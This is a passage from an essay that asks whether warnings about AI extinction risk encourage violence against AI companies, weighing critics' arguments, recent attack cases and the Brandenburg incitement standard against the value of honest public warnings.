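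Of these reasons, the principle against harming people who aren't liable is therefore the hardest to overturn among those that still allow ordinary self-defence. The argument that violence fails is easier to overturn, but it may be more useful with someone who no longer cares about principles. Campaigners have good reason to give both arguments, since a person who has heard only that attacks backfire might conclude that attacks would be acceptable if they worked.

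### Whether warnings are to blame

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes critically about the AI safety movement, told Goldman that predictions of imminent extinction can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" even if no one calls for violence. She cited a 2024 documentary in which Elmore urges activists to see how little time they have. Weiss-Blatt accepts that Elmore never advocates violence but thinks Elmore raises the stakes. City Journal likewise warns about isolated young people in communities that keep "ratcheting up the moral stakes".

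These critics have a plausible case. A person who believes that everyone he loves will soon die has a stronger motive to do something desperate than a person who doesn't. According to the federal complaint, Moreno-Gama wrote about "our impending extinction". Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal* describing some activists who believe they must stop an AI apocalypse "by any means necessary". Leaders who know that some of their listeners are young and frightened have some responsibility for the effect of their words.

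But the two San Francisco cases can't show that warnings cause violence. The charges against Moreno-Gama and his lawyer's account of psychosis could both be true, and delusions are often about things in the news. Simon Taj, whose conviction the English Court of Appeal upheld, mistook a stranded electrician for a terrorist, and few people would conclude from his case that the police should stop warning about terrorism. People are also hostile to AI for reasons other than fear of extinction. In April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note that read "no data centers".

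A warning also differs legally from incitement. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court held that the government may punish a speaker for advocating law-breaking only if the speech is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. An honest estimate of the chance of extinction meets neither condition. If people had to keep quiet about every danger that might provoke an unstable listener, they could not discuss nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, and the public would lose its chance to respond peacefully.

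That reply works better for honest warnings than for some of the other things activists say. Someone who says "AI may kill us all" asserts only the first premise of the argument for violence, but adding that a particular executive is murdering your children and that no government will ever stop him asserts several more. These further claims need their own evidence, which speakers rarely have. A careful speaker would state the uncertainty along with the estimate, avoid presenting a forecast as an attack in progress, and tell frightened listeners what they can lawfully do.

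The same standard applies to people who mock the movement. A critic who tells believers that they would attack AI companies if they were sincere also supplies the missing premises, and may reach the same unstable listeners. Yudkowsky accuses some supporters of faster AI development of doing this on purpose because they expect violence to discredit their opponents. Their motives are hard to prove, but their public taunts come closer to recommending violence than most warnings about AI do.

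Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warns against grouping peaceful campaigners with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thinks that ignoring their concerns can feed extremism, and points out that the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the nineteenth century, turned to violence after nobody listened to them. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argues that the group's protests "give people something other than violence to do". Nobody has measured whether such groups divert more people from violence than they push towards it, but when Kirchner disappeared, his former colleagues warned the companies.
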